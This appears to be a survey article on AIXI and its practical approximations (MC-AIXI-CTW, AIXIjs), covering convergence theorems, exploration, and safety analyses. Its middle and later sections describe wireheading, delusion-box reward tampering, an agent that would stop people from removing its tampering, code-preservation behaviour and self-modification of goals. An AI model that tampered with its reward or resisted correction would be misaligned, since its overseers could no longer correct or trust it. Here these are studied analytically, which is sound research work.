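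The two levers from the first section show what can go wrong when the number of simulations is limited. With five pulls left, trying the doubtful lever first is better by only 0.1. But the first simulations choose the later pulls at random, so the doubtful lever averages only 1.6 against 1.9 for the steady one. If the search stops early, the agent will pull the steady lever and learn nothing. Even if every simulation played the later pulls perfectly, the doubtful lever's total would be either 5 or 2, with a standard deviation of 1.2, so it would take almost 600 simulations to bring the standard error down to 0.05, half the difference between the levers.

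MC-AIXI can also misjudge unlikely disasters because it estimates an action's value by sampling. AIXI counts every possible percept with its exact weight, whereas 500 simulations of an action will miss a one-in-a-thousand outcome about 61% of the time. If the outcome occurs in one of the simulations, the average gives it twice the correct weight. We can infer that proving AIXI avoids some improbable catastrophe does not prove the same for MC-AIXI with a fixed number of simulations.

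### A short horizon and forced exploration

In principle, AIXI can plan over its whole remaining lifetime, but MC-AIXI always plans a fixed number of steps ahead. Anything that would happen beyond this horizon does not affect the search. Veness and colleagues used horizons from two steps in a simple poker game to twelve in a small grid.

An agent with a short horizon may see no value in exploring. In the lever example, an agent with a horizon of three pulls will always choose the steady lever, even if it has a million pulls left and could gain a great deal by learning about the other lever. Veness and colleagues therefore make the agent take random actions, often at first and then less and less often.

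In the Tiger game used to test MC-AIXI, one door hides a tiger and the other hides gold. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and opening the other gains 10. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. At cycle t, the agent acts at random with probability 0.99 × 0.9999<sup>t</sup>, which adds up to about 9,000 random actions in the 25,000 cycles it needed to learn to play almost perfectly. If all three actions are equally likely, a third of the random ones open the tiger's door. That is acceptable when the agent only loses points, but if the tiger were fatal, a new agent would survive about three cycles on average.

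Forced exploration has no counterpart in AIXI, which explores only when its own beliefs make exploring worthwhile, so by the definitions, a result that AIXI avoids an action because it expects harm does not apply to MC-AIXI while it is still exploring. Random actions can also correct a false belief that the agent would otherwise never test. They are much less likely to carry out a long plan, since a particular sequence of ten moves, with four options each, comes up about once in a million tries.

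### What the convergence theorems cover

Theorem 2 of Veness and colleagues concerns the agent's value estimates. It assumes that the true environment μ is itself a set of suffix trees, one for each percept bit, with fixed probabilities at the leaves and depths within the agent's limit. Write Υ for the agent's mixture, b for its lifetime and H for its maximum horizon. Then for every policy,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{b}\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(v_\Upsilon-v_\mu)^2\big]\;\le\;2H^3r_{\max}^2\Big[\sum_j\Gamma_j+\sum_j L_j\Big(\tfrac12\log\tfrac{b}{L_j}+1\Big)\Big].$$

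The left-hand side adds up the squared differences between the policy's value under the mixture and its true value. On the right, r<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward, Γ<sub>j</sub> is the description length of the true tree for bit j, and L<sub>j</sub> is its number of leaves. The logarithmic form applies once b is at least L<sub>j</sub>. The right-hand side grows only logarithmically with b, so the average squared error shrinks to zero.

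Suppose the percept is a single bit that is also the reward, the true tree is the three-leaf one with a maximum depth of three, and the horizon is ten. Values then lie between 0 and 10. The bound allows a typical error of about 6 over 1,000 cycles, which guarantees very little, and about 0.25 over a million cycles.

The theorem applies to a computable model and gives a rate of convergence, which is more than has been proved for AIXItl. But it covers only exact values under the mixture and does not account for ρUCT's sampling error. It also evaluates a policy only on the histories that policy produces, so the agent's estimates become accurate for the actions it takes but can stay wrong for actions it never tries. The theorem applies only if the environment is a set of bounded suffix trees.

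Theorem 3 concerns an agent that plans exactly over its whole remaining life, using a mixture over a countable set of environments. If these environments are all *n-Markov*, *stationary* and *ergodic*, the agent's average reward approaches the best possible as its lifetime grows. An environment is n-Markov if the next percept depends only on the current action and the last n cycles, stationary if this dependence never changes, and ergodic if some policy would make every possible stretch of n cycles recur infinitely often.

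Intuitively, ergodicity means that the agent can recover from any mistake, so over a long enough life, the reward it loses while learning has a negligible effect on its average reward. In an environment with a trap, one wrong step can lower every later reward, so this argument fails. Safety questions about AIXI often concern such steps, for example the agent destroying itself or rewriting its own code. Theorem 3 does not cover them because it excludes the environments in which they are possible.

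Veness and colleagues suggest that Theorem 3 and the convergence of ρUCT together give reason to expect near-optimal behavior from MC-AIXI in these environments. They admit that the argument "isn't completely rigorous", because the leaf estimator averages over a continuous range of probabilities. CTW's mixture therefore contains uncountably many models, while the theorem allows only countably many. They argue that a fine grid of probabilities at each leaf would behave almost identically, which seems reasonable, and leave the continuous case for future work. The horizon is a bigger gap, because Theorem 3 is about an agent that plans to the end of its life, while the agent they ran looks at most twelve steps ahead.

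### The test games and later versions

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine games. In the eight smaller ones, including noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors and a four-cell maze, it played almost optimally given enough experience and search. After five million cycles of simplified poker, for example, it won 0.06 chips per cycle, roughly the maximum possible against a perfect opponent (1/18). It did at least as well as the rival algorithms U-Tree and Active-LZ in every comparison the team ran.

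Pacman was much harder, with about 10<sup>60</sup> possible states. The agent saw only nearby walls and a few bits about food and ghosts. With a horizon of four, it learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase them after eating a power pill. None of the games contains a permanent trap. In Pacman, for example, a new episode begins when a ghost catches the agent.

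The experiments provide less evidence about planning than about learning. When Veness and colleagues replaced ρUCT with a simpler planner that tried each first action and then played at random, most scores barely changed. The exception was a version of Tiger in which the agent can listen only while sitting but must stand before it opens a door, where the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97. Safety arguments about AIXI often involve plans of many steps, but only this game really tested planning that far ahead.

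Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound. They proposed, among other things, letting the trees branch on logical conditions about the history instead of on raw bits. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) takes a broadly similar approach. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still describes practical approximations in terms of MC-AIXI's basic design, a Bayesian mixture combined with Monte Carlo tree search or another reinforcement learning algorithm. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) cites MC-AIXI when it describes practical approximation as a key area of interest. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), discussed in a later section, does without a model of the environment.

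### AIXIjs

Most demonstrations of AIXI's safety problems come from another program, AIXIjs, which Aslanides introduced in *AIXIJS* (2016). It runs in a web browser and lets the user compare AIXI with several variants. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes the AIXIjs experiments as the only non-trivial ones on AIXI apart from those with MC-AIXI-CTW.

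The usual environment is a maze on a 10 × 10 grid with a dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends there. Moving across an empty tile carries a penalty of 1, and bumping into a wall carries a larger one. The agent observes only which of the four neighboring tiles are walls, so it cannot tell a dispenser from an empty tile until it receives a reward. Some mazes also contain traps, which the agent can never leave.

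AIXIjs keeps ρUCT but does not use CTW, because CTW would learn a maze too slowly for a demonstration of a hundred or so cycles. Aslanides instead built models by hand. In the main set of models, the agent knows the maze's layout and all its rules, and is unsure only where the dispenser is. Each free tile gets one hypothesis, so there are at most 100, and all usually start with equal weight. A single reward from the dispenser rules out every hypothesis but one. In a second set, the agent has separate beliefs about each tile and has to learn the layout as well.

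The demonstrations include an agent that takes over its own reward signal and one that never moves because it expects traps. They show how AIXI's action rule, with an approximate search, behaves once an experimenter has supplied the relevant hypotheses. They do not show that an agent would form those hypotheses from experience, as an agent using CTW would have to. They also cannot test the effect of AIXI's preference for simple environments, because the hypotheses usually have equal weights.

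Typical settings are 600 simulations per decision, a horizon of six steps and a run of 200 cycles. Planning takes up well over 99% of the running time. The search distinguishes situations by their history rather than by the agent's location, so it wastes many simulations on plans that move back and forth, such as left, right, left, right.

Aslanides measured the planner separately from learning by using an agent that knows the true environment. With very few simulations, the agent never found the dispenser. Its performance approached the optimum as the number of simulations grew, and about 400 seemed to be a realistic minimum for this maze. An agent that also has to learn would need more, because uncertainty about the environment makes its simulations more varied.

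The length of the planning horizon made little difference in the maze. The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the horizon, so planning further ahead helps little without many more simulations. In many mazes, a learning agent can do well with a horizon of two steps by moving toward nearby tiles that might hold the dispenser.

A second environment, the "chain", gave a very different result. One action always gives a reward of 4 and returns the agent to the start. The other gives a reward of 1,000, but only if the agent keeps choosing it for a full circuit of six steps. The agent found the best policy only with a horizon of six or more. The result also depended on the search constant C. At 0.01, the agent took the small immediate reward. Between 0.05 and 0.5 it played optimally, and from 1 upward it found the large reward only some of the time. Aslanides used C = 1 as the default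 in the other planner tests, so a setting that works in one environment can be a poor choice in another.

Aslanides compared the reward-seeking agent with two agents that ignore reward and seek percepts that are unlikely under their models. Such agents tend to get stuck watching noise in a world with some randomness. The only noise in this maze comes from the dispenser, so once they find it they stay there and happen to collect the reward. It remains unexplained why they earned clearly more on average than the reward-seeking agent, since all three had the same models, starting weights, discount, horizon and number of simulations.

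Aslanides suggested that noise might be easier for the planner to find than reward, but giving the reward-seeking agent 2,000 simulations made little difference. A bug in the search was also possible but unlikely, because the agents' code differed only in the line that defines what they value. Aslanides had expected the reward-seeking agent's score to be an upper limit for any agent with the same models and starting weights. That limit strictly applies only to exact planning and to the average over all possible dispenser locations, whereas the test used a single maze and a sampled search of six steps. The result therefore doesn't contradict the theory, but the size of the difference remains unexplained.

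## Wireheading and the delusion box

People intend reward to measure how well an agent does a task. But AIXI's action rule only adds up the reward numbers in its percepts, so if the agent can raise those numbers without doing the task, the rule favors doing so. Researchers call this wireheading, after a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner in which rats kept pressing a bar that sent current into the reward center of their brains. The wiki entry *Delusion Box* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an early argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users tried to train it to do.

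Wireheading differs from exploiting a badly written reward function. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) gives an example of the latter, in which an AI that was meant to race a boat instead circled one spot to collect a stray reward. That reward function worked as written. A wireheading agent corrupts the reward signal or whatever produces it, which it can do even if the reward function is perfect.

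### The delusion box and four agents

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) turns the idea into a formal argument. It splits the environment into an inner environment, which contains the task, and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent's senses. Each action has two parts. One part goes to the inner environment, and the other is a small program d that the box runs. When the inner environment outputs o<sup>e</sup>, the agent receives d(o<sup>e</sup>). At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

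The delusion box represents any means an agent could use to change its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) calls the box a precise analogy to the bar that rats press in wireheading experiments, when the agent learns from reward.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that all plan as AIXI does but maximize different things.

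| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward over the next m steps | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, judged from its observations, with the credit halved for each step of delay | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | The total weight of the environments it has ruled out by a set future time | Not consistently |

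AIXI is the reward-seeking agent with the universal prior. Let P be the probability it gives to there being a box, and let r̄ be the reward it expects per step without using one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Programming the box to output a reward of 1 is worth at least P. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, since even a world without a box pays no more than 1. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

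$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work yields a reward of ½ per step, the threshold for P is ⅔, and if it yields 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. These figures assume the worst case for the box. Suppose instead that honest work yields ½ per step in either kind of world, and that trying to use a box that isn't there loses only one step's reward. With ten steps to go, a working box adds 5 to the total reward and a failed attempt loses ½, so trying is worthwhile once P exceeds 1/11. With a hundred steps to go, the threshold is 1/101, so an agent that looks far ahead needs little evidence to find tampering worth trying.

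The goal-seeking agent's threshold for using the box can be low even without a long horizon. If three faked observations would satisfy the goal and reaching it without the box takes ten steps, faking it takes seven fewer steps and avoids seven halvings, so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent makes the box output something easy to predict, because the real world would keep surprising it.

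The knowledge-seeking agent has an incentive to avoid the delusion box. It cannot learn which of the environments with a box it is in from observations it wrote itself, so it has to look at the inner environment to learn more.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves because they replace their observations of the world. The reward-seeking agent only has to overwrite the reward, so it can leave its other observations intact and still act competently, for example against anyone who might switch off the delusion box. Ring and Orseau argue that when the environment can also overwrite the agent's code, an optimal reward-seeking agent with a box behaves, in a simple special case, exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

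Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" with "arguments" because not all of them have rigorous proofs. Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows the true environment, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly. More importantly, they assume in a footnote that the agent has already explored and assigns the box a high enough probability for the argument to work. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* cites Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking", but their argument doesn't support "eventual" because it doesn't show that the probability will ever get that high.

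### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument that a reward maximizer will wirehead needs five premises:

1. The agent's models include a way to tamper with the reward.
2. The agent gives that possibility enough probability.
3. Its search finds the actions that carry out the tampering.
4. Enough of the gain falls within its planning horizon.
5. It values the reward signal itself, whatever produces it.

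The table shows how far each premise holds for AIXI and two of its approximations.

| Premise | AIXI | AIXItl | MC-AIXI-CTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models include tampering | Yes, if a program can compute its effects | Yes, through the same mixture | Only as a pattern in recent bits |
| Enough probability | Depends on the prior and the evidence | Also depends on what a program can justify in time | Usually only after a trial |
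| Search finds it | Yes, exactly | Only if an admitted program does it and has the highest claim | Depends on the number of simulations |
| Gain within the horizon | Depends on the horizon or discount | Depends on the horizon | Only if it comes within a few steps |
| Values the signal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, including those in which some sequence of actions fixes the reward at its maximum. In that sense, AIXI's hypotheses already include the delusion box. Majha and colleagues classify AIXI as an agent that cannot affect its own reward channel, because it is outside its environment. But the environment produces the reward, so an environment program can let the agent's actions change all later rewards.

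AIXI can also come to believe that such a box exists without having used one. A short program that describes a robot's body and surroundings might best explain what the cameras have shown, and that program would also imply what cutting a certain cable does to the reward. Whether AIXI gets this evidence depends on its history, and whether it looks for it depends on its prior. As with the two levers, it may never run the experiment that would show whether the box exists.

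For other agents, people sometimes dispute the premise that the agent values the reward signal. In the comments on *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, one person suggests that an AI would reject wireheading if it judged its plans by its current value model. Another replies that reinforcement learning already evaluates plans with the current value function, so the result depends on what that function contains. AIXI's current standard for judging a future is, by definition, the sum of the rewards it will receive, so a future with a captured reward signal scores very well.

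AIXItl's programs output claims about value based on the same mixture and rewards as AIXI's, so the incentive to wirehead remains. But a tampering program must meet AIXItl's three limits, justify a higher claim than its rivals, and stay selected until it finishes or is replaced by a program that continues the plan. With tight limits, any of these conditions can fail. We can infer that where AIXItl's choices approach AIXI's as its limits grow, AIXItl will wirehead as AIXI does once the limits are large enough, though nobody knows how large that is.

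AIXItl could favor tampering more than AIXI does because it favors claims that are easy to justify. To claim a high value for honest work, a program has to establish how much reward the work will bring in each of many possible worlds. For tampering, it may be enough to establish that the reward stays at its maximum afterward. AIXItl could therefore choose tampering over a better honest plan whose value takes too long to compute. This is an inference from the definitions, and no theorem or experiment addresses it.

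### An act the agent has never tried

MC-AIXI-CTW can represent the situation after tampering quite well. If the reward has been at its maximum for the past few cycles, a suffix tree can predict that it will be at its maximum again. Predicting this before the agent tampers is difficult, because CTW learns which bits tend to follow which recent bits and has no model of a cable, a sensor or a supervisor from which it could work out the effect of a new action. A sign explaining what a button does would just be more context, useful only if similar bits had come before similar rewards.

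For example, suppose that the action and the reward are single bits and the context is only the latest action. The agent has taken action 0 ten times, receiving a reward of 0 each time, and has never taken action 1. Its model mixes two trees, one that uses the action and one that doesn't, with equal initial weights. The trees have made identical predictions so far, so their weights are still equal. The tree that doesn't use the action gives a 1/22 chance of a reward after action 1. The other tree has no data for action 1, so it gives 1/2. The agent averages the two and predicts a reward with probability 3/11, or about 27%.

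The agent gives action 1 a 27% chance of producing a reward, six times the 1/22 chance it now gives action 0, so it will try action 1 at once. It would give the same 27% whether action 1 captured the reward signal, did nothing or wrecked the machine. The agent therefore tries the action without knowing anything about its effects, unlike AIXI, which could tamper because it had worked out the consequences.

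If action 1 brings a reward of 1 just once, the weight of the tree that uses the action rises to 11/12, and the predicted chance of another reward rises to about 70%. A CTW agent is therefore likely to repeat tampering that it has discovered by chance. With the longer contexts of the real agent, the numbers would differ and the learning could take more trials. If a single act fixes the reward permanently, the agent can take it at random during forced exploration, without having learned anything.

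*AI Risk Demos* makes a related point about DQN, a learner that does not plan. DQN repeats moves that have worked before in the same situation, so it would have to try a harmful strategy many times. This might misleadingly suggest that people would always notice and switch an AI off in time. MC-AIXI-CTW does plan, but only with regularities from its experience. If a route has many unrewarded steps, the agent has nothing to generalize from until it happens to complete the route through a random sequence of actions.

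The fixed reward format also limits how much the agent can gain by tampering. Veness and colleagues code each reward as a whole number of one to eight bits, shifting rewards upward where necessary so that none is negative. In the Tiger game the reward takes seven bits, so the largest code is 127. With a shift of 100 points, that code would mean a reward of 27, compared with 10 for finding the gold. The agent cannot represent a reward of a million points, so it cannot plan for one.

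This rules out a reward large enough to outweigh everything else, but not wireheading. In the 4 × 4 grid, the reward is a single bit and the trained agent averages 0.24 per cycle. A reward bit stuck at 1 would yield about four times as much.

None of the nine games lets the agent tamper with its reward, so they provide no direct evidence. We can infer from the definitions that MC-AIXI-CTW would seldom foresee how to wirehead but would often continue once it had started.

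### The tile in AIXIjs

The experiments on wireheading use AIXIjs, in which the experimenter writes the agent's models by hand. Aslanides added a blue tile to the usual maze. Once the agent steps on it, every later reward is the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about 10<sup>16</sup>, compared with 100 from the dispenser.

The agent began by searching for the dispenser normally. When the blue tile came within its horizon of six steps, it stopped searching and went straight to the tile. After that, every action gave the same enormous reward, so the agent had no reason to prefer one to another.

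Majha and colleagues built three more versions of the tile and ran experiments on grids from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20. The four tiles work as follows:

- the original replaces the reward signal with the maximum;
- one changes the reward function so that every state earns the maximum;
- one replaces the observations, so that the agent seems to be surrounded by gold;
- one changes the observation function, so that every tile looks as if it contains gold.

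Versions of the delusion box that alter observations give an incentive only to an agent whose reward depends on what it observes. AIXI as usually defined receives its reward separately from its observations, so seeing gold that isn't there would not increase its reward. But a real machine has to calculate the reward from sensor readings, and Majha and colleagues argue that this gives the agent a reason to falsify those readings.

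In tests by Majha and colleagues, agents wireheaded with all four kinds of tile. Agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, while those with a long enough horizon took it consistently. The researchers report no success rates or numbers of runs, so it is unclear how often the limited agents missed it.

The agents almost certainly knew what the tile did, though neither team says so outright. Aslanides's standard models leave the agent unsure only of where the dispenser is, and Majha and colleagues likewise say that their agent knows every other cell from the outset. The agent's behavior also suggests this, since it could not have headed for a tile it had never visited to get a reward it had never received unless its model already contained that reward.

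The experiments therefore test planning rather than discovery. They show that a sampled search with a limited horizon can find and choose tampering that is already in the agent's model. In Aslanides's other set of models, the agent has to learn what each tile is, but it still could not have discovered what the blue tile does, because those models include only empty tiles, walls, dispensers and traps, none of which alters the agent's sensors.

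The size of the tile's reward also makes the test easy. If just one of 600 simulations reaches the tile, the average reward for that simulation's first action rises above ten trillion, while six steps at the dispenser can give at most 600. If the tile gave only slightly more reward than the dispenser, the agent would need much more accurate estimates to prefer it.

### A tile eight steps away

Suppose the blue tile is eight steps away and the agent knows exactly what the tile does. The agent has five actions (four moves and staying put) and runs 600 simulations per decision.

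With a horizon of six, no simulation can reach the tile, so the agent behaves as if the tile didn't exist, no matter how many simulations it runs. AIXI with the same horizon would also ignore the tile.

With a horizon of ten, AIXI would certainly find the tile because it considers every sequence of actions, but the sampled search may miss it. There are 5<sup>8</sup> = 390,625 sequences of eight actions, so if just one of them leads to the tile, 600 random simulations have about a 0.15% chance of including it. The agent would need roughly 270,000 simulations for a 50% chance.

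The shape of the maze matters a great deal here, because it determines how many sequences lead to the tile.

| Position of the tile | Horizon | Chance that 600 random simulations reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Eight steps away | 6 | 0 |
| Eight steps along a corridor, with no detours | 10 | 0.15% |
| Eight steps along a corridor, allowing for two wasted steps | 10 | 3% |
| Four across and four down on an open floor, with no detours | 10 | 10% |
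| Three across and three down on an open floor | 6 | 54% |

These figures assume that the simulations are random throughout. ρUCT actually favors actions that have done well so far, but the tile's reward cannot affect the search until a simulation reaches the tile. A possible dispenser in the other direction may draw the search away. But the agent searches again after every step, so it gets more chances to find the tile as it wanders closer. This fits what Majha and colleagues saw. A longer horizon brings more tiles into range and gives each simulation more time to reach one.

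The agent's failure to find the tile is a poor safeguard, because the same weakness makes it miss distant dispensers. With more simulations or a better search, it would find both the tile and the dispensers.

### Advanced agents and the provision of reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne ask how an agent would come to believe in tampering. They imagine a device that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen so far. One is that the reward equals the number on the display, and the other is that it equals the number the camera sees.

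The explanations make different predictions only if something comes between the display and the camera. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward is then 1, the agent has learned that its reward depends on the camera's view, and its best plan is to keep the paper in place and stop anyone from removing it. The agent cannot tell from past data which explanation is right, because the two numbers have always matched.

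The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its world at least as well as people do.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what an experiment is worth.
- It has no strong built-in bias toward the explanation its designers had in mind.
- The experiment costs little.
- With enough possible actions, the agent has some way to take control of the reward.
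- A sufficiently advanced agent can get the better of people who try to stop it.

This fills the gap left by Ring and Orseau's footnote. An agent that thinks tampering is merely possible may still find it worth testing, as the 1/11 threshold in the earlier example suggests, and a successful test raises the probability enough for the argument to hold. AIXI fits the assumptions about hypotheses and planning better than any real agent could, though its prior might still heavily favor one explanation.

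MC-AIXI-CTW does not fit the assumptions of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument. Its hypotheses are only patterns in bits, so it cannot distinguish the number on the display from the number the camera sees. It predicts and maximizes the signal without representing anything behind it. The argument therefore concerns what happens as approximations improve, and it gives little reason to expect deliberate tampering from those people have run.

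One reply is that designers use reward to convey what they want, and an agent that treated reward as evidence of their wishes would see that the piece of paper gives no information about them. This is a fair objection to the claim that every advanced agent trained with reward must seek reward, but it doesn't apply to AIXI, AIXItl or MC-AIXI, which are all defined to maximize the number itself. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne also argue that interpreting reward as evidence may not be enough on its own, because an agent that only approximately solves the problem of learning what people want could interfere with that evidence in a similar way.

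### Changing what the agent maximizes

In the proposed remedies, the agent does not value the signal itself. Hibbard proposes defining the agent's utility over its model of the world. The agent infers the state of the world from its history, predicts how each plan would change that state, and scores the result. A cleaning robot of this kind gains nothing by covering its camera, since in its model the floor is still dirty. Hibbard compares this to a person who foresees that an addictive drug would change what they value and rejects it because of what they value now.

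A forum post, *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, applies a similar idea to AIXI's formula. It moves the sum of rewards inside the sum over environment programs and then replaces it with a utility U that depends on the program itself:

$$\sum_p 2^{-|p|}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_p 2^{-|p|}\,U(p,\,a_{1:m}).$$

According to the post, U only has to determine everything that happens in the program and score how desirable it is. This is hard because the program may be any piece of code that reproduces the percepts, and U would have to identify a clean floor, or a healthy person, in all of them.

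Hibbard acknowledges that the remedy requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one will fail in simpler ways first, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That is true of large errors, but an approximate model could be good enough for everyday tasks and still be wrong about the rare situations in which a sensor's reading doesn't match the world.

CTW's trees contain only probabilities for percept bits. They have no variable for the state of the floor, so a utility over the world has nothing to refer to. The handmade models in AIXIjs do represent the maze, so one could define a utility over the positions of the agent and the dispenser, but only because a person chose what the models describe.

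Majha and colleagues raise a further problem for agents that can edit their own memory. If reward depends on stored beliefs, an agent might write in whichever belief yields the most reward, or change the routine that updates its beliefs. An agent that scores such an edit by the world it expects to result gains nothing from it, but one that scores it by the belief it expects to hold afterward has a reason to make the edit, which is another form of wireheading. Majha and colleagues did not test this case.

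Tom Everitt and Hutter proposed value reinforcement learning in 2016, which keeps the reward signal but uses it as evidence. A person with an unknown utility function u* assigns the state s an inner reward u*(s). The state may also include a delusion d<sub>s</sub>, which alters this number on its way to the agent, so the agent observes

$$r=d_s\big(u^*(s)\big).$$

The agent starts with probabilities for the possible utility functions, updates them on the rewards it observes, and maximizes the utility it then expects.

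This alone isn't enough if the agent updates as though rewards were always honest. Suppose it gives equal probability to two utility functions. One assigns 1 to state A and 0 to state B, and the other does the reverse. If the agent goes to A and leaves the signal alone, it has an even chance of a reward of 1, so its expected utility is ½. If it goes to A and also fixes the signal at 1, it will conclude from the tampered signal that the person likes A, and so expect a utility of 1.

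Everitt and Hutter therefore allow an action only if, in every state it could lead to, the agent's world model gives each reward the same probability as the agent's beliefs about utility imply. In the example, the beliefs about utility imply an even chance of 0 or 1 in state A. After tampering, the world model predicts 1 with certainty, so the rule forbids tampering. Nobody has to list in advance which actions count as wireheading. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) later covers wireheading and delusion boxes alongside other sources of misalignment, such as misspecified reward functions, and describes ways to remove each.

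The rule can detect tampering only if the world model predicts its effect. A CTW agent that has never tried an act makes much the same prediction whether the act is harmless or captures the reward signal, so the rule could not tell the two apart. Estimates from a few hundred simulations would also almost never match exactly, even for actions that don't tamper with the reward, so an approximate agent would need some tolerance for differences. Too much tolerance could let it accept a small or unlikely distortion of the reward, and too little might leave it with no permitted actions.

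## Self-modification by exact and by error-prone agents

Tampering with the reward signal changes what an agent receives but not the agent itself. A robot that can reach its reward wiring can probably reach its own program too. It could replace its goal with an easier one, damage the code that makes its plans, or improve that code. AIXI by definition cannot do this, because its actions affect only the environment and nothing in the environment can change AIXI. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic". Researchers had to alter AIXI's formula to study self-modification, so their theorems are about the altered agents, not AIXI itself.

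### Code that the environment can rewrite

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, gave an AIXI-like agent the power to change its own code, and let the environment read that code but not write to it. They also introduced the Simpleton Gambit, which offers the agent an extremely high reward for turning itself into a simpleton that always takes the same default action. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains, an agent that maximizes utility should accept a genuine offer, because by assumption no other choice would give it as much reward. If the agent mistakes a false offer for a genuine one, it gives up its ability to choose its actions for very little reward.

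In the companion paper that introduced the delusion box, Ring and Orseau let the environment change the agent's code too. Each action includes a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action, and the code that the agent proposes to run next. The environment returns an observation and the code that will choose the next action. This code may differ from what the agent proposed. A machine outside the environment runs it infinitely fast.

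AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will take the best available action at every later step. Ring and Orseau replace that maximum with the action that the returned code c would take:

$$v(h,a)=\sum_{o,\,c}\rho(o,c\mid h,a)\,\Big[\,w\,u(h')+v\big(h',c(h')\big)\Big].$$

Here ρ represents the agent's beliefs, h′ is the history after the new observation and code arrive, u(h′) is the utility of h′, and w is the weight of that step. If the best next action has value 10 but the returned code would choose one with value 2, AIXI's formula uses 10, while this one uses 2.

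The new formula explains why a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can behave like one that only tries to preserve its code. In Ring and Orseau's special case, the code either stays intact or becomes a simpleton that makes the box output a reward of 0. While its code is intact, an optimal agent sets the box to output 1. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is running, so maximizing reward and preserving the code are the same goal. This argument applies to an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to eventually do the same, but do not prove it.

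An agent that cares only about its code may also stop exploring. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent assigns this environment enough probability, it never takes the action again, so it never learns whether the action has become harmless.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) later dropped the outside machine, so that the environment also computes the agent and limits its time and memory. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, Orseau said the usual separation between agent and environment is fairly safe as long as nothing can alter the agent's brain, but source code is even easier to tamper with than a human brain.

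### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* which changes an agent would choose to make to itself. In their model, each action consists of an ordinary action and a choice of the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. A utility function scores each step between 0 and 1. The agent can make any change at any time, and the change has no direct effect on the world. Real agents have fewer options, but an agent that refuses harmful changes when it can make any change will also refuse them when its options are limited.

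Learning does not count as self-modification here, because a learner that acts differently after new experience is still following the same policy.

Everitt and colleagues compare three ways for an agent to value an action that leads to the history h′:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{t+1}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\,\big]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{t}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\,\big]\\
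\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{t}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\,\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The agent has utility function u<sub>t</sub> and policy π, and its action installs u<sub>t+1</sub> or π<sub>t+1</sub> for the next step. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores the whole future with its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what the new policy would do. These values are unnormalized discounted sums, so they range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ) instead of 0 to 1.

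Their chess example shows the difference, and we can add some numbers to it. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10. An agent that plays carefully scores 0.6 per step. It then discovers a command that replaces its utility function with one that always outputs 1. With the new function, every move seems equally good, so the agent would play carelessly and score 0.1 per step by the original function. The move it makes along with the command is still careful.

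| Agent | Value of accepting the new goal | Value of declining | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 6 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 1.5 | 6 | Declines |

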